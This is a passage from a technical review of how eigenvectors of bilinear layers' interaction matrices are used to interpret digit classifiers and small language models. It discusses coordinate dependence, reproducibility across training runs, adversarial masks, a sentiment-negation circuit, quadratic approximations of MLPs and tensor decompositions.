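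*Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) applies the same distinction to principal component analysis, which uses the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. When the second and third of four eigenvalues are equal, the data determine the first and fourth eigenvectors up to sign. The data also determine the plane spanned by the second and third eigenvectors, but not the axes within it, so statements about individual entries of the second eigenvector have no basis in the data.

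The projector still gives some information about individual inputs, because its j-th diagonal entry is the squared length of the part of input direction j that lies in the subspace. In the example these entries are ½, ½ and 1, so x₃ lies entirely in the subspace, while x₁ and x₂ each have half their squared length in it. For a digit classifier, one could display the diagonal entries as an image, which would show which pixels the subspace is sensitive to, but not which pixels have to be bright together.

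The distinction matters for Berkes and Wiskott's unit 4, whose top two eigenvectors are shifted versions of one striped pattern with almost equal eigenvalues. The position of the stripes in the top eigenvector is therefore largely arbitrary, but the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors describes the unit's response to stripes at any position. Pearce and colleagues found a similar pair for the digit 5, whose top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions. If their eigenvalues are close, these positions may be equally arbitrary.

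### Changing the input coordinates

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, properties that depend on how we measure lengths and angles in the input space. Rotating the coordinates preserves lengths and angles, so it rotates the eigenvectors and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Stretching one coordinate does not preserve lengths and angles, so it can change the eigenvalues.

The choice arises whenever another matrix comes before the bilinear layer. In the digit classifiers, an embedding matrix E turns the pixels p into the layer's input x = Ep, so the output is

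xᵀQx = pᵀ(EᵀQE)p

Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of Q and translate them into pixels. Since q_i·x = (Eᵀq_i)·p, the pixel pattern for q_i is Eᵀq_i. One can also fold the embedding into the interaction matrix and compute the eigenvectors of EᵀQE. The two procedures agree if the rows of E are perpendicular and equally long, but generally not otherwise.

For a small example, return to Shewchuk's matrix with the rows (3, 2) and (2, 6), and let the embedding double the first input, so that x₁ = 2p₁ and x₂ = p₂. The output is

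3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₂² = 12p₁² + 8p₁p₂ + 6p₂²

and EᵀQE has the rows (12, 4) and (4, 6). The table compares the two procedures, without scaling the patterns to length one:

| | Eigenvectors of Q, translated into p | Eigenvectors of EᵀQE |
|---|---|---|
| Top pattern | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Other pattern | (−4, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Eigenvalues | 7 and 2 | 14 and 4 |
| Angle between the two patterns | 59° | 90° |

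Both procedures rewrite the output exactly as a weighted sum of two squares. In the left column, the patterns are perpendicular as functions of x but not as functions of p. The top patterns differ because each procedure finds the best input of length one, but the two measure length differently.

Translating q_i into pixels also involves a choice between two images. One is the pattern Eᵀq_i, which shows how strongly each pixel affects q_i·x. The other shows the pixels that produce the input x = q_i. These images differ when the coordinates are stretched. In the example, the top eigenvector of Q is (1, 2), for which the first image is (1, 1) and the second is (½, 2).

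With an embedding, the earlier conclusion that Q does not depend on how the weights express a function holds only for the bilinear layer, not for the whole network. If we replace E with RE, W with WR⁻¹ and V with VR⁻¹, where R is any invertible matrix, every image still gets the same scores, but Q changes, and the translated eigenvectors usually change too. Using EᵀQE removes this ambiguity, because it depends only on the score as a function of the pixels. It also means measuring length by pixel brightness, which is itself a choice.

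### What survives a change of coordinates

An invertible change of coordinates preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues (Sylvester's law of inertia). In the example, both matrices have two positive eigenvalues. The number of positive eigenvalues is the largest dimension of a subspace on which the output is positive everywhere except at the origin. This dimension depends on the function, not on the units of its inputs. The same argument applied to −Q covers the negative eigenvalues.

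An embedding from 784 pixels to 300 entries is not invertible, but if its rows are linearly independent, folding it into the interaction matrix preserves the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues and adds 484 zero eigenvalues.

Changing coordinates can change the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. If we use √|λ_i|(q_i·x) as new coordinates, every nonzero eigenvalue becomes 1 or −1. For example, the bowl of Shewchuk's matrix, which has eigenvalues 7 and 2, becomes round, so any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. Any claim that a few eigenvalues dominate therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Covariance-weighted truncation chooses the coordinates from data.

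Layers with biases face the same issue because the constant appended to the input can have any nonzero value. For the output x₁² + 2x₁, appending 1 gives an enlarged matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1.62 and −0.62. Appending 10 instead shrinks the off-diagonal entries to 0.1 and changes the eigenvalues to 1.01 and −0.01. Both matrices have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as Sylvester's law requires, but the negative one looks negligible in the second matrix.

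Dropping the negative eigenvector would be a mistake, because its activation cancels the positive eigenvector's at x₁ = 0. The extended input there is (0, 10), and the two activations are −0.98 and 0.98. With an appended 1 instead of 10, they are −0.45 and 0.45. The larger constant therefore increases the error from dropping the negative eigenvector, even though it shrinks the magnitude of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

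### Consistency across training runs and model sizes

If eigenvectors reflect what a task requires, networks trained on it from different random starting weights should have similar eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers in both of their papers, but matched the eigenvectors differently in each.

In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues searched other classifiers for the best match to each positive eigenvector of a classifier with 300 dimensions, averaging over five random initializations per model size. They compared the patterns as pixels because each network has its own embedding, so its internal coordinates mean nothing in another network. Among models of the same size, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. Matches were weaker when the sizes differed more, but a model with only 30 dimensions still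 reached 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors. They note that patterns with such moderate similarities can still look alike.

For the later paper, Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors in rank order, the first with the first and the second with the second. Averaged over all ten digits and five runs, the similarity between the top eigenvectors of models of the same size was 0.8 to 0.9, and it was generally higher for larger models. The top eigenvectors were also mostly similar between models of different but similar sizes.

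Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put an activation function back into one factor of the bilinear layer and decomposed the weights as if the function were absent. Averaged over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had a similarity of 0.95 to those of an ordinary bilinear layer, and no similarity fell below 0.5. The eigenvectors thus seem to survive a moderate change to the layer, although their contributions no longer add up exactly to the modified layer's output.

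Pearce and colleagues do not say how they handled signs in either comparison. With arbitrary signs, similarities of 0.9 and −0.9 would occur about equally often and average to roughly zero, so they probably used absolute values or matched the eigenvectors' signs before comparing them.

Taking the best match also raises the similarity scores, because the search can choose among many candidates. For random vectors with 784 entries, the best of 300 candidates would have a similarity of only about 0.1. The classifiers' patterns are far from random, since they share smooth strokes and a concentration near the center of the image, so the best match among eigenvectors for a different digit would be a more informative baseline.

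Matching by rank is stricter, but it can mislead when eigenvalues are close. For example, two runs might learn nearly the same patterns for all ten digits, but with the top two eigenvectors for one digit swapped. Nine similarities of 0.95 and one of 0 average 0.86. The average would be the same if every digit had a similarity of 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees, so it can't distinguish a swap in one digit from moderate differences in all ten.

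Neither way of matching can detect a rotation within a pair. Suppose two runs compute exactly the same function, but one returns q_1 and q_3 from the example above and the other returns a and b. Every similarity between the two sets is then 0.71 in magnitude, however one matches them.

Comparing subspaces avoids these problems. If the columns of matrices A and C are the top k eigenvectors of the two runs, with each set first made orthonormal in pixel coordinates, then the singular values of AᵀC are the cosines of what Yu and colleagues call the principal angles between the subspaces. For the rotated pair, both cosines are 1. The value of k should fall at a clear gap in the spectrum, since otherwise the subspaces themselves may be unstable.

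Pearce and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so part of the disagreement they measured could be rotation within shared subspaces. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in sparse autoencoders, where many features rarely reappear when training starts from a different random seed, but the subspaces they span do reappear. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also reports stable subspaces despite disagreement between individual components.

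## Tests of whether eigenvectors are features

Eigenvector activations add up to the layer's output by algebra, even when the weights are random, so this sum is not evidence that a single eigenvector is a feature, meaning a unit that the layer uses for one recognizable purpose. Similarity across networks is not enough evidence either, because separately trained networks can have similar top eigenvectors even if those eigenvectors mean nothing to a person.

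Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a decomposition can reproduce a network's activations almost perfectly and still describe a different algorithm. Their tensor similarity measure can confirm that a decomposition computes the same function as the layer on all inputs, but it can't show which of two equivalent decompositions better describes what the layer has learned. For example, x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so both forms get a perfect score.

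### A task with a known rule

The clearest evidence for the second claim comes from a task with a known labeling rule. In 2023 Stephen Casper trained a small convolutional network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes, and challenged interpretability researchers to work out the secret rule. An image is labeled True if it resembles one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that 1, with black and white exchanged.

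*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII* (2023) describes how Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the rule. They had the digit images and several hints, including a picture that turned out to be the target. They ran the network on the images and applied principal component analysis to the activations of a 200-neuron layer, which showed the images arranged in a V shape. They then generated, for each neuron, an image that strongly activated it, and many of these images looked like a 1 or its negative. After some trial and error, they found a rule that matched the network's answers for 96.2 percent of images. To check their explanation, they replaced neurons' activations with those from other images that the explanation treated as equivalent, and 93 to 94 percent of the network's answers stayed the same.

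Their rule has a form that suits a bilinear layer. Let t be the target image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let s be the dot product of the input with t − ½, where the ½ is subtracted from every pixel. An image is True if s lies outside a certain interval. If m is the midpoint of this interval and r is half its width, the condition is

(s − m)² − r² > 0

Apart from the threshold r², this is a single square, which one eigenvector can compute. The full expression expands to s² − 2ms + m² − r². A layer without biases can produce the s² term but not the linear and constant terms, so this classifier needed biases, though most of the others did not.

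Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier with biases on this task and decomposed the direction True minus False. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. Displayed as an image, the top eigenvector showed the target 1, and it could perform the task alone. Its positive region matched images like the target, and its negative region matched images like the target's negative. The learned bias contributed negatively, which provided the threshold. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularization.

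This recovered the target without any images or hints, but the comparison with the earlier solution is unequal. Pearce and colleagues had to train their own network because the method does not work on Casper's convolutional network, and the solution had already been published. The task also can't show that eigenvectors are better than other decompositions, because when only one eigenvalue matters, the output is λ_1(q_1·x)², and any way of writing this as a single square must use the same direction.

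### Masks that change predictions

If eigenvectors affect a classifier's output, changing an image along one of them should change that output in a predictable way. Pearce and colleagues tested this with adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the classifier mistake it for a chosen digit. They built the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the classifier.

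Adding an eigenvector's own pattern could activate several eigenvectors at once, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. Pearce and colleagues instead took a set of top positive eigenvectors and computed the pseudoinverse of the matrix they form. This gives one mask per eigenvector, whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with every other eigenvector in the set. For example, if the set contains the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the mask for the first is (1, −1.33), which points 53 degrees away from that pattern. This difference in direction may be why the mask for an eigenvector that resembled a 3 did not itself look like a 3.

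Adding α times the mask for q_i to x changes that eigenvector's activation from λ_i(q_i·x)² to λ_i(q_i·x + α)² and leaves the activations of the other eigenvectors in the set unchanged. Because of the square, the activation rises only if α has the same sign as q_i·x or more than twice the magnitude of q_i·x.

On average, masks made from the top three eigenvectors reduced accuracy significantly more than shuffled masks, which contained the same pixel values in random positions. They also made the classifier choose the intended digit more often. Pearce and colleagues had trained the classifier on noisy images, which should have made it harder to fool.

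This is causal evidence that the eigenvectors point in directions the classifier uses, but shuffling is a weak baseline. It destroys the smooth strokes in a mask and leaves something like random noise, which this classifier had learned to tolerate. A mask based on the difference between the average images of two digits would have been a stronger baseline. The test also can't show that individual eigenvectors are the right units. Any unit vector between two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues produces an output between those eigenvalues, so a mask that mixes the two eigenvectors should also raise the digit's score.

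### Overfitting at the edges of images

Inspecting the eigenvectors also revealed a problem that was not apparent from accuracy. In Pearce and colleagues' first paper, a digit classifier trained without regularization reached 98.05 percent accuracy on validation images, but its eigenvectors had large values near the border, where pixels are almost always black. Adding Gaussian noise to the input of each layer during training removed these values and raised accuracy to 98.34 percent. Adding weight decay as well made the eigenvectors look cleaner but lowered accuracy to about its level without regularization.

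In the later paper, they used these border patterns to make masks that attack an unregularized classifier. Although they restricted the masks to pixels that were active in fewer than 1 percent of images, the masks caused more errors than shuffled versions. An analyst could thus find a weakness by looking at the eigenvectors and exploit it by hand, without the optimization that usually produces adversarial examples.

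Pearce and colleagues attribute the border patterns to overfitting, possibly to a few unusual images. Some of the patterns may simply be left over from random initialization. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its embedding weights is zero, so without weight decay these weights keep their starting values. The attack shows that the classifier responds to border pixels, but not whether training caused this.

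Other forms of regularization were less effective. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the border patterns smoother without removing them, and even strong dropout did not help. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* approximates an ordinary ReLU classifier with a quadratic function and describes a related pattern over the course of training. The function's top eigenvector for the digit 3 begins as noise, is easiest to recognize between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, and later develops visual artifacts as the network overfits.

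An eigenvector that concentrates on border pixels describes the layer as accurately as one that looks like the digit 3. So how readable the eigenvectors are depends partly on how the network was trained, and hard-to-read eigenvectors may be a sign of a problem in the network.

### Explaining individual predictions

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to explain two predictions. The first was for a badly drawn 5, which the classifier recognized correctly. The positive eigenvectors contributed about equally to the scores of 5, 6 and 8, all of which the image somewhat resembled. The 5 scored highest because the negative eigenvectors lowered its score the least.

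The second image was a 2 that the classifier mistook for a 7. Its top stroke was unusually horizontal and its slanted stroke was unusually vertical, so it activated the top eigenvector for 7 more than the eigenvectors for 2. The negative eigenvectors contributed little.

The contributions in these explanations add up exactly to the scores. Descriptions such as "horizontal top stroke" come from looking at the eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues did not test these descriptions, for example by redrawing the stroke and predicting how the scores would change.

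### Eigenvectors with several meanings

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Pearce and colleagues found polysemantic eigenvectors in both settings they studied in 2024. One eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s of different slants, and the top eigenvector for "swim" responded both to "love to" and to people putting on clothes.

They expect more such mixing when inputs are sparse, meaning that only a few of many possible features are present at once. If every digit occupied just one quarter of the image, for instance, they think a single eigenvector would probably contain unrelated patterns for all four quarters. A small calculation shows why this could happen. Let y₁ and y₂ measure two perpendicular patterns that never occur together, so that at least one of them is always zero. On every such input,

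y₁² + y₂² = (y₁ + y₂)² = (y₁ − y₂)²

The first version needs two hidden neurons and has two equal eigenvalues. The other two versions need only one neuron, and each has a single eigenvector that combines both patterns. In the last version, the patterns have opposite signs, much like the slanted 1s. Weight decay does not favor keeping the patterns separate, at least in the single-output layer considered earlier, because two eigenvalues of 1 have the same sum as one eigenvalue of 2.

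If a layer has learned one of the merged versions, the mixing comes from the layer, not the eigendecomposition, because the layer's one neuron is just as mixed as its one eigenvector. No analysis of the weights alone can show that the two patterns never occur together. This supports Pearce and colleagues' view that eigendecomposition alone won't be enough to find features with a single meaning.

There is little evidence on how common mixing is in language models. Pearce and colleagues read the passages that most activated the "swim" eigenvectors and described these eigenvectors as mostly having one meaning. In the maze-solving agent, Oozeer and colleagues found that the inputs with the highest activations tended to be uninformative, and they had considerable difficulty interpreting the eigenvectors without data.

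### Features that are not perpendicular

Eigenvectors of the same interaction matrix are perpendicular, but features need not be. Suppose a layer detects two features, with unit vectors f and g as their directions, and outputs (f·x)² + (g·x)². If the angle between f and g is 60 degrees, the top eigenvector lies along f + g, which merges the two features, and has eigenvalue 1.5. The other lies along f − g and has eigenvalue 0.5. At 20 degrees the eigenvalues are 1.94 and 0.06, so dropping eigenvectors with small eigenvalues would probably leave only the merged one.

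When there are more features than dimensions, the eigenvectors can be unrelated to the features. For example, if three equally strong features lie in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the sum of their squares is 1.5x₁² + 1.5x₂². This sum depends only on distance from the origin, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors.

If the components of a task are themselves perpendicular, there is reason to expect training to keep them apart. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* analyzes a layer that learns to match a target matrix through gradient descent with very small steps and small starting weights. Under these assumptions, the strength c_i of each learned component changes at the rate

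−(a_i² + b_i²)(c_i − s_i)

where s_i is the component's strength in the target, and a_i and b_i measure how much of the layer's two weight matrices already lies along the component. Each c_i moves toward s_i, and the strengths of the other components do not appear in the equation. However, the components in this analysis are the target's singular vectors, which for a symmetric matrix can be chosen as its eigenvectors. If the features of the task overlap, these are already mixtures, and training would reproduce the mixtures.

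One of the paper's experiments used overlapping components. The target was

x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three blocks of the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. Each active hidden neuron of the bilinear model specialized in one of the two interactions. By removing neurons, the researchers could delete nearly all of the first interaction while keeping more than 90 percent of the second.

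Removing eigenvectors may not allow this. In the smallest version of the task, each block is a single number and the target is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The only eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are (1, √2, 1)/2 and (1, −√2, 1)/2, with eigenvalues of about 0.71 and −0.71. Both weight x₁ and x₃ equally, so removing either eigenvector damages both interactions equally. With longer blocks, the two interactions can depend on different parts of x₂, and the eigenvectors may separate them better. The paper did not test this, and cautions that its results for algebraic tasks may not carry over to images or other less structured data.

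### The sentiment-negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues' most detailed example from a language model shows both the value and the limits of eigenvectors. It is a small circuit in their six-layer TinyStories model that reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not" or "never". They say they cherry-picked it.

The circuit computes two SAE features with almost opposite decoder directions (cosine similarity −0.975). After a negation, the not-good feature raises the scores of words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", and the not-bad feature raises the scores of words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues named the features after the phrases they help to complete.

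They looked up which pairs of input features had the largest weights for the not-good feature. The pairs combined a feature for negation with one that promotes negative words. Neither kind of feature had much effect by itself, so the circuit resembles an AND gate. A feature that promotes positive words had the opposite effect when combined with negation.

The interaction matrix for the not-good feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two roughly perpendicular factors should produce such a pair, with one eigenvector along their sum and the other along their difference. Let a and b be the input's components along the positive and the negative eigenvector. Keeping only these two eigenvectors gives the output 0.62a² − 0.66b². The table shows its values for an idealized case in which negative sentiment adds 1 to both a and b, positive sentiment subtracts 1 from both,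 and negation adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b:

| Input | a | b | Activation of positive eigenvector | Activation of negative eigenvector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Negation | 1 | −1 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 2 | 0 | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.64 | −2.64 |

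Sentiment or negation alone activates both eigenvectors, but the activations nearly cancel. Someone who studied only the positive eigenvector would conclude that the layer responds to sentiment alone and to negation alone. Neither eigenvector represents sentiment or negation, the two concepts people would use to describe the circuit.

Pearce and colleagues interpret the two eigenvectors together. When they plotted the strongest input features in the plane of the two eigenvectors, the features formed clusters that lined up with two directions whose meaning is known. One is the difference between the unembedding directions of "bad" and "good", and the other is the layer's input for a text consisting only of "not".

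The original factors can even be recovered from the two eigenvectors, because a difference of two squares is a product:

0.62a² − 0.66b² = (0.79a + 0.81b)(0.79a − 0.81b)

In the idealized case, the first factor responds almost only to sentiment and the second almost only to negation. No other pair of linear factors has the same product, apart from changes in order and scaling. Two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs can therefore identify two features exactly, even though neither eigenvector is one of them. This works only if the other eigenvalues are small enough to ignore. When there are several large eigenvalues of each sign, the output can be written as a sum of products in many ways.

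The other eigenvectors also matter for the not-good feature. On inputs where the feature was active, the output from the top two had a correlation of 0.66 with its true activation, which corresponds to about 44 percent of the variance. For large activations, the correlation was 0.76. In the broader test of SAE features described earlier, most features exceeded 0.75 with two eigenvectors, so this circuit was not chosen for an unusually good fit. But that test measured only how well eigenvectors predict activations, not how many of the other features have an equally simple explanation.

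### Overlapping features in higher-rank matrices

Pearce and colleagues say that perpendicular eigenvectors may be hard to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to the bilinear tensor. A dictionary can contain overlapping directions, so it could represent f and g in the earlier example separately. But it would need a criterion for choosing among the many sets of directions that reproduce the same function, such as a preference for using few of them at a time. In their first paper, they also proposed studying which eigenvectors tend to be active together, in case some make sense only as a group.

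Later findings give some support to interpreting groups of directions together. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports that structures spanning several dimensions are common in language model activations. It recommends looking for understandable combinations and interactions instead of isolated directions. Eigenvectors could still be a way to find the relevant subspace, even if the individual vectors have no separate meaning.

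### Larger models and missing comparisons

It is unclear whether these results extend to larger models. The classifiers had one or two bilinear layers, and the sentiment-negation circuit comes from a model with 33 million parameters. The largest model in the SAE tests had 335 million parameters, but for that model Pearce and colleagues measured correlations and did not explain individual features. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions between layers that will be harder to interpret fully.

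Logan Riggs, a coauthor of the tensor similarity paper, is more pessimistic about current methods. In *If You're Interpreting Less Than 1B Parameter Models* (2026), Riggs argues for building transformers from bilinear components but reports being unable to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). Riggs also reports difficulty with even some toy algorithmic tasks. This is one researcher's experience with whole models, including attention layers, so it doesn't show that eigenvectors in particular have failed.

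Suitable large models are also scarce. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says that deployed models still use gated layers and that obtaining a bilinear one requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues avoided training from scratch by gradually removing the activation function from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with the activation function kept. They did not report an analysis of the converted model's eigenvectors.

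The most useful missing experiment is a comparison of the eigenvectors with other exact decompositions of the same layer. An analyst could randomly mix the eigenvectors into other filters that give the same output, as Berkes and Wiskott did for one of their visual units. Since the output would be the same, the eigenvectors could only be better by being easier for people to understand. The comparison could also include the layer's hidden neurons and the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Judges who did not know which method had produced a direction could describe what activates it, and others could use the descriptions to predict its activations on new inputs. Pearce and colleagues relied on their own reading of images and text.

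## Extensions to other layers and to non-orthogonal components, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 method requires an exactly quadratic layer, which rules out the SwiGLU layers of most current language models. It also gives every output direction its own set of perpendicular eigenvectors, even if several outputs depend on the same overlapping features. Since 2025, researchers have tried to relax both restrictions.

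### Fitting a quadratic function to another layer

An analyst who can't change a model's layers can approximate them. In February 2025, Belrose and Rigg showed in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* how to find the quadratic function that approximates a given MLP layer with the least mean squared error over inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, a Gaussian requires the fewest further assumptions, so the fit should depend less on peculiarities of a dataset. The quadratic function's coefficients form an interaction matrix for each output, which can be eigendecomposed as in a bilinear layer.

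The calculation is a linear regression. If z is a long vector that contains the inputs and all their pairwise products, any quadratic function of x is a linear function of z plus a constant. The best coefficients for an output f(x) are therefore

Cov[z]⁻¹ Cov[z, f(x)]

where Cov[z] contains the covariances between the entries of z, and Cov[z, f(x)] their covariances with the output. One would normally estimate these from samples, but Belrose and Rigg calculate them from the weights. The difficult part is the average of σ(y)x_jx_k, where y is the number that enters a neuron's activation function. For Gaussian inputs, one can write x_j = α_j + β_j y + ε_j, where the remainder ε_j is independent of y. Doing the same for x_k and multiplying out gives

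E[σ(y)x_jx_k] = β_jβ_k E[σ(y)y²] + (α_jβ_k + α_kβ_j) E[σ(y)y] + (α_jα_k + Cov[ε_j, ε_k]) E[σ(y)]

where E stands for the average. Every average on the right involves only y, and ReLU and GELU have explicit formulas for them. (The paper prints the last bracket as a product instead of a sum, which is a misprint.)

The result is simple for a ReLU neuron without a bias. Suppose that the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and that w has length one, so that y = w·x. Then

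ReLU(y) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y²

The quadratic part is a single square, so the neuron adds a multiple of wwᵀ to the interaction matrix. This parabola accounts for 96.7 percent of the neuron's variance. The fit is much worse for a rarely active neuron. ReLU(y − 2) is positive for 2.3 percent of inputs, and the best parabola accounts for 35 percent of its variance. A quadratic fit may therefore miss much of what a layer does in response to rare patterns.

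### The quadratic part of a gated layer

In a gated layer, hidden neuron a computes (w_a·x)σ(v_a·x). ReLU(y) equals ½y + ½|y|, and Swish and GELU can likewise be written as ½y plus a function that is the same for y and −y. If e is this second function, the neuron computes

½(w_a·x)(v_a·x) + (w_a·x)e(v_a·x)

Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of the second term but leaves any product of two entries of x unchanged. If every input is as likely as its negative, the second term is therefore uncorrelated with these products and affects only the linear part of the best quadratic fit. So for a SwiGLU layer without biases, the interaction matrix of this fit is exactly half that of the bilinear layer with the same weights, and has the same eigenvectors.

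*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) studies gated layers by expanding their activation functions in powers of the input. The expansion of Swish begins with ½y + ¼y², so the quadratic term of a SwiGLU neuron is again ½(w_a·x)(v_a·x).

The quadratic part can leave much of a layer's output unexplained even when its eigenvectors are correct. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the quadratic part of a ReLU-gated neuron with perpendicular weight vectors accounts for 50 percent of the neuron's output variance. The linear part accounts for another 32 percent, which leaves 18 percent unexplained. For an ordinary ReLU neuron under the same conditions, the two parts together leave only 3 percent unexplained.

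### How well the approximation works

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to classify handwritten digits. The quadratic fits explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs on synthetic inputs, drawn from a Gaussian mixture that matched the mean and covariance of each digit class. They derived formulas for gated layers too, but did not test them.

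The high percentage is partly due to the shape of ReLU, since a parabola fits a single bias-free neuron about as well. It was not guaranteed, however, because the well-fitted parts of different neurons can cancel in the output and leave the errors.

Despite the paper's title, these quadratic fits came only partly from a closed formula. The covariance matrix for the 307,720 pairs of pixels in a digit image has about 95 billion entries, but it is diagonal for inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, which makes the calculation easy. The researchers started from the solution for such inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

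They also tracked the fits during training. The unexplained variance of the best linear fit began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while that of the quadratic fit hardly changed. They conclude that the network was learning largely quadratic features during this period.

A causal test removed from every image the directions that mattered most to the linear fit. Removing four of the 784 dimensions lowered the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 percent. Removing ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. The network evidently relies on these directions, but the experiment did not test the eigenvectors of the quadratic part.

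When a quadratic fit is poor, its eigenvectors describe the fit exactly but give little information about the layer. A cubic fit would be more accurate, but with 1,024 inputs it would need about 179 million cubic coefficients for each output. Belrose and Rigg regard degree two as the practical limit for large models and acknowledge that their approach can do little by itself when the best quadratic fit is poor. They suggest applying it to the MLP layers of transformers but leave this to future work.

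### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Abohwo and Mosen instead designed an activation function that changes a bilinear layer only moderately. They wanted to keep its readable weights while matching the performance of SwiGLU. Their function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), acts on one of the two factors. In the version they used for their experiments,

σ(y) = (y − c·sgn(y)) / (1 + s|y|)

where sgn(y) is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of y, c is 0.01 and s is 0.5. Apart from a tiny jump at zero, σ(y) is close to y when y is small, so the neuron is nearly bilinear. As y grows, σ(y) levels off at 2, and the neuron's output approaches 2(w_a·x), which is linear.

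The layer is therefore not quadratic, and the eigenvector activations no longer add up to its output. For example, if both factors are 10, a bilinear neuron outputs 100 and an SQS neuron outputs 16.65. Abohwo and Mosen do not report how large this discrepancy is in their trained networks. The similarities to bilinear eigenvectors mentioned earlier (0.95 for the most important ones and never below 0.5) do not measure it, because Abohwo and Mosen ignored σ when computing the eigenvectors.

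A quadratic fit would give a more accurate interaction matrix. If w_a and v_a are perpendicular and the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances, the fit multiplies each neuron's usual matrix by the average slope of σ. Neurons that often receive large values of y then contribute less.

The comparison also lacks a SwiGLU control. Ignoring the activation function gives the right eigenvectors for the quadratic part of a SwiGLU layer, at least when the inputs are symmetric and the layer has no biases. A SwiGLU network trained on the same images might therefore have eigenvectors just as similar to the bilinear network's, in which case SQS would have no advantage in this respect.

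Abohwo and Mosen report these results at the end of training:

| | Bilinear | SwiGLU | SQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, loss | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 97.80% | 97.80% | 97.85% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| TinyStories, loss | 1.907 | 1.904 | 1.902 |

SQS improved on the bilinear layer most clearly for clothing images. The language model had only four layers, and all three losses were within 0.005 of each other, so there was little performance to recover.

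Another option is to fine-tune a gated model to work without its activation function, as Pearce and colleagues did with TinyLlama. In their June 2024 experiments, the validation loss after 500 million tokens was 2.354, compared with 2.294 for a fine-tuned copy that kept the function. They warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably.

### Shared components in the bilinear tensor

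Decomposing the whole bilinear tensor B into terms shared across outputs would avoid needing a separate orthogonal basis for each output. Each term would combine an output vector with an input pattern, and the patterns would not have to be orthogonal. The layer's hidden neurons already provide one such decomposition, which is sometimes unique, but another might be easier to interpret.

For a single output, Arefin and colleagues prove how many terms are necessary. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of Q. Writing the output as a weighted sum of squares takes at least n₊ + n₋ squares, which is the number that the eigendecomposition uses. Writing it as a sum of products of two linear functions, like those that hidden neurons compute, takes only

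max(n₊, n₋)

In the running example, 4x₁x₂ + x₃², the eigenvalues are 2, −2 and 1, so the output needs three squares but only two products. We reach this minimum by pairing eigenvectors that have positive eigenvalues with those that have negative ones and factoring each difference of squares, as in the sentiment-negation circuit. A sum of m products, like a layer with m hidden neurons, has at most m positive and m negative eigenvalues, so fewer products would not be enough.

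A trained matrix may have hundreds of small nonzero eigenvalues, and these counts are then informative only after someone decides which eigenvalues to ignore.

Approximating several outputs at once is harder than truncating one matrix. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees a closest matrix of any given rank, but a tensor may have no closest approximation with a given number of terms. Arefin and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of terms needed for an exact representation from the number needed to come arbitrarily close, which is called the border rank. Suppose that a layer has the two outputs 2x₁x₂ and x₁². Representing both exactly with shared squares takes three squares, but two can come as close as one likes. One approximation is

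(100, 1)(x₁ + 0.01x₂)² + (−100, 0)x₁²

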